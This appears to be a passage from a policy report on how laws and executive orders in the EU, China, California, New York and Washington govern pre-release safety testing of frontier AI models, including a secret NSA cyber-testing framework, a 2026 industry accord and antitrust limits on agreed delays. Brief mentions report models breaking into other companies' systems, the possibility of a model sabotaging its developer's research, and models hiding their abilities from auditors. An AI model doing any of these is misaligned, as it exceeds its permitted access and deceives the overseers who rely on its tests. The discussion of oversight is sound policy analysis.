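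The act leaves the details to a code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply. Signatories keep a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office each update, as Zhu notes. They also report to the office on each model. The code asks them to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

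Much of this information goes to officials, and signatories have to publish summaries only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. A European developer could therefore follow the code and publish almost nothing. This may partly explain why Mistral had no published results in the Future of Life Institute's index, but outsiders can't check.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023. They require any company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the developer assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must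 be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse.

Chinese developers therefore face a compulsory test with a pass mark, which California and New York do not impose. But the test mainly concerns what a chatbot tells the public. A model could pass and still be able to help with a cyberattack or to sabotage its developer's research. The measures also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they do little about internal deployment.

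| | Must the developer test? | Who sees the results? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | Only as its own framework promises | The public, in summary | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Only as its own framework promises | The public, in summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union, from August 2025 | Yes, for systemic risks | Mainly the AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
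| China, from August 2023 | Yes, mainly for content | The authorities | Set by other laws; officials can suspend the service |

### Washington drops one order and writes another

The US federal government had a reporting rule before any state did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share the results of their safety tests with the government (CGTN, 2026). President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

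In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing models, and OpenAI named it among the outside testers of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Its access to models still depended on agreements with the companies, including further ones in 2026, rather than on a law.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 includes a clause under which it gives way to any federal law that overrides it.

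Six months later the same administration wanted to see new models before their release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry. Tom's Hardware reported that the draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and the version Trump signed on 2 June gave it 30.

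The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a particular model is over it, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
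3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A company that takes part may still feel some pressure. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the government is a large customer for many of these developers. Fenwick adds that the public usually gets a model only after the partners do, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

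Thirty days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 in the European code and longer than any outside test in the table of testing times. But it is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would also comply. The order does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly. It also covers only one danger, while the White House commitments of 2023 listed five areas for red-teaming, including biological weapons and self-replication.

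The narrow scope has some justification. By summer 2026 models were breaking into real systems, and the NSA knows more about hacking than any private tester does. It can also compare a model with secret methods. But a model that is harmless by this measure might be dangerous by another, and a company could still truthfully announce that the government had tested it.

### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls (limits on what companies may supply to foreigners) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though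 the order disclaims one.

The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a release if it wants to, at least when the developer hosts the model itself. But it is a poor example of testing before release, because the models had already been released. It also wasn't based on any published standard, so other developers couldn't tell which abilities or safeguards would lead to the same treatment.

That uncertainty could weaken the norm. A developer that expects officials to punish alarming results has a reason to look less hard for them or to describe them vaguely. Karnofsky described a similar pressure inside Anthropic when a bad result might have forced the company to pause. A clear rule for all developers would reduce the temptation to hide results but not remove it. This is one reason to have outsiders run some of the tests.

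### A framework that the public can't read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the tests and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official announced that both were finished, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure a model or report the results. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

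CBS News (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished in September. By then, groups on the left and the right had jointly called for its release. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies, because they saw the rules in a preview that largely left out developers of open-source models.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It had reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, cites the government's index and reports that officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages,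 and withheld them all. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

Some secrecy is sensible. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, and attackers might learn which methods worried the NSA. These risks are a weaker reason to withhold the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme, all of which Protect Democracy had asked for.

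The secrecy makes a norm harder to sustain, because a norm depends on companies expecting one another to comply. If Google can't tell whether Meta gave the government its model for 30 days, two days or not at all, the scheme gives Google little reason to allow more time. The White House could privately tell the companies what the others did, as the nuclear industry's inspectors did with their grades, and may already be doing so.

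The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that research centres which already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take extra time, but unlike private testers, it would not need to stay on good terms with the companies to keep its access.

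### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the Biden commitments in 2023, are not listed.

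The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said a company would first review its own risks, outside auditors and evaluators would then examine them, and its board would independently review the auditors' reports. He called it "a start" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

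There were no dates in it until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
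| End of January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check whether it is keeping to the accord |

According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They are an obvious response to the summer's break-ins, and they also apply inside the companies, where a test just before release comes too late.

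The audits are harder to assess. Stan notes that the companies set no date by which an auditor must finish. When METR refused to call its early work auditing, it lacked enough access, freedom to publish, and an agreement that its findings would bear on the release. The deadlines don't guarantee these things either. As recently as February, Anthropic said that no established organisations did the kind of independent review it wanted. Six companies now have four weeks to hire somebody, and they may well choose accounting or security firms that can check whether a procedure exists but not whether a model is hiding its abilities. The chemical industry's experience with certifiers suggests that such audits might change little.

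Still, the accord gives dates, which the 2023 commitments did not. So by mid-January, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why.

### Does the law change what it pays to do?

In the two-company game, a law can make testing the better choice by raising the penalty for skipping, or the chance that somebody notices.

California's penalty is tiny for the companies it covers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has the full duties. Anthropic's shares were worth $1.5 trillion in November, 1.5 million times that amount. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million. A fine of that size might outweigh the gain from launching a few weeks early, but California's would not. A lawsuit by the attorney general could hurt a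 company more than the fine, through bad publicity and the documents it would have to hand over.

The law helps more with detection. Before 2026 a developer could release a model without a system card, call it "experimental" and publish the card later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53 a large developer must publish its summary by the time it releases the model, and the duty depends on computing power instead of what the developer calls its product. The duty also covers substantially modified versions. A false statement about catastrophic risk is also illegal, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. The imaginary company Larkfield, which boasted of "extensive safety testing" after ignoring the results, would have had to summarise those results if it was big enough to be covered.

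A serious gap in the American laws is that a developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish its risk assessments, even if its model is as capable as a larger company's. It only has to publish such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Lawmakers wanted to spare small companies, even though SB 53 itself states that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The exemption is misguided for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after its release, however small the company that released it. The computing threshold will also miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

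Apart from any fines, a law can also assure a company that wants to test properly that its rivals will do the same, provided the law covers them and somebody enforces it. In Gan's model, a rule that bound all three companies achieved far more than restraint by one. No American rule yet limits how fast a developer can go, so this argument applies to what laws could do and only weakly to what they do now.

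### What voluntary practice gave the lawmakers

California and New York have, to a considerable extent, made the companies' own practices compulsory, which is what Barnes hoped for in 2023. California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, and that not all of them reported enough. New York's law includes nearly the same finding. Both laws let a developer comply by putting the required information in its system card, so a format that companies invented now has legal standing.

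Lawmakers made compulsory what the leading companies were already doing. This probably made the laws easier to pass, because a company that has already published a safety framework finds it awkward to argue that it can't publish one. It also limited what the laws require, because lawmakers dropped measures those companies weren't already taking, such as regular outside audits.

Both states' laws depend on the norm because they require a developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the leading developers test more thoroughly, the others may have to explain why they lag behind. But the consensus and the legal duty both weaken if the leaders all test less.

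### Could the minimum replace the norm?

Once a law sets a minimum, a company may stop doing anything beyond it and defend itself by saying that it obeys the law. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise very little in their safety frameworks, because they can be fined for not doing what they promised.

Companies can respond by keeping two documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the legal requirements and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that the compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that Anthropic had removed the first three from its website, so readers can't check its list of changes against them. If the attorney general can enforce only the compliance framework, Anthropic's more ambitious promises remain voluntary.

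Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing alone doesn't show that the law was the cause, since Karnofsky had wanted the change for about a year and the company gave other reasons. SB 53 requires only summaries, yet in September 2026 Anthropic published more than 200 pages on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. So far, the legal minimum has not replaced the norm among the leading developers. Less enthusiastic developers are more likely to do only what the law requires, though even that would be an improvement for a company that used to publish nothing.

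How long a rule lasts depends partly on who made it. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, as Trump did with the one behind Biden's reporting rule, while California's law stands until the legislature, a court or Congress removes it. But within a year and a half Trump was asking for early access to models, after they had become much better at hacking. Officials of either party may want to test AI once it threatens something they are responsible for. They will probably test for that threat first, and may lose interest if the threat fades.

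### When is it legal to agree to wait?

Companies could agree among themselves to finish certain tests before any of them releases a model. In the United States, this would be risky because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, and an agreement to delay new products closely resembles an agreement to sell less.

On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Rivals can make similar statements without having agreed to anything, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies had an agreement. But the suit may make executives more careful about what they say in public, and a norm spreads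 partly through such statements. A promise like Anthropic's, to delay a model if all its competitors are careful too, is especially awkward because a plaintiff could present it as an offer to them.

Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. White House approval may not help either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and approved.

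Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because they could have different work in mind. Companies can share test methods, report flaws to each other and pay for common research with fairly little risk, and the Frontier Model Forum already exists for this. Agreeing not to release any models before a set date would be riskier.

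A waiver would let companies make that second kind of agreement and escape the dilemma without waiting for a law. The objection is that the companies asking for it have the most to gain from less competition. In the name of safety, they might delay products that customers want or set tests that only rich companies can afford. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which discussions are legally safe, but their guidance would not bind courts or stop customers from suing.

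Making testing compulsory would avoid most of the problem. If a statute required every developer to give outside testers four weeks with a new model, the companies would all wait four weeks without any agreement among themselves. No American law requires this. Without one, letting test results delay a release remains both the hardest part of the norm for a company to keep alone and the riskiest part for companies to promise one another.
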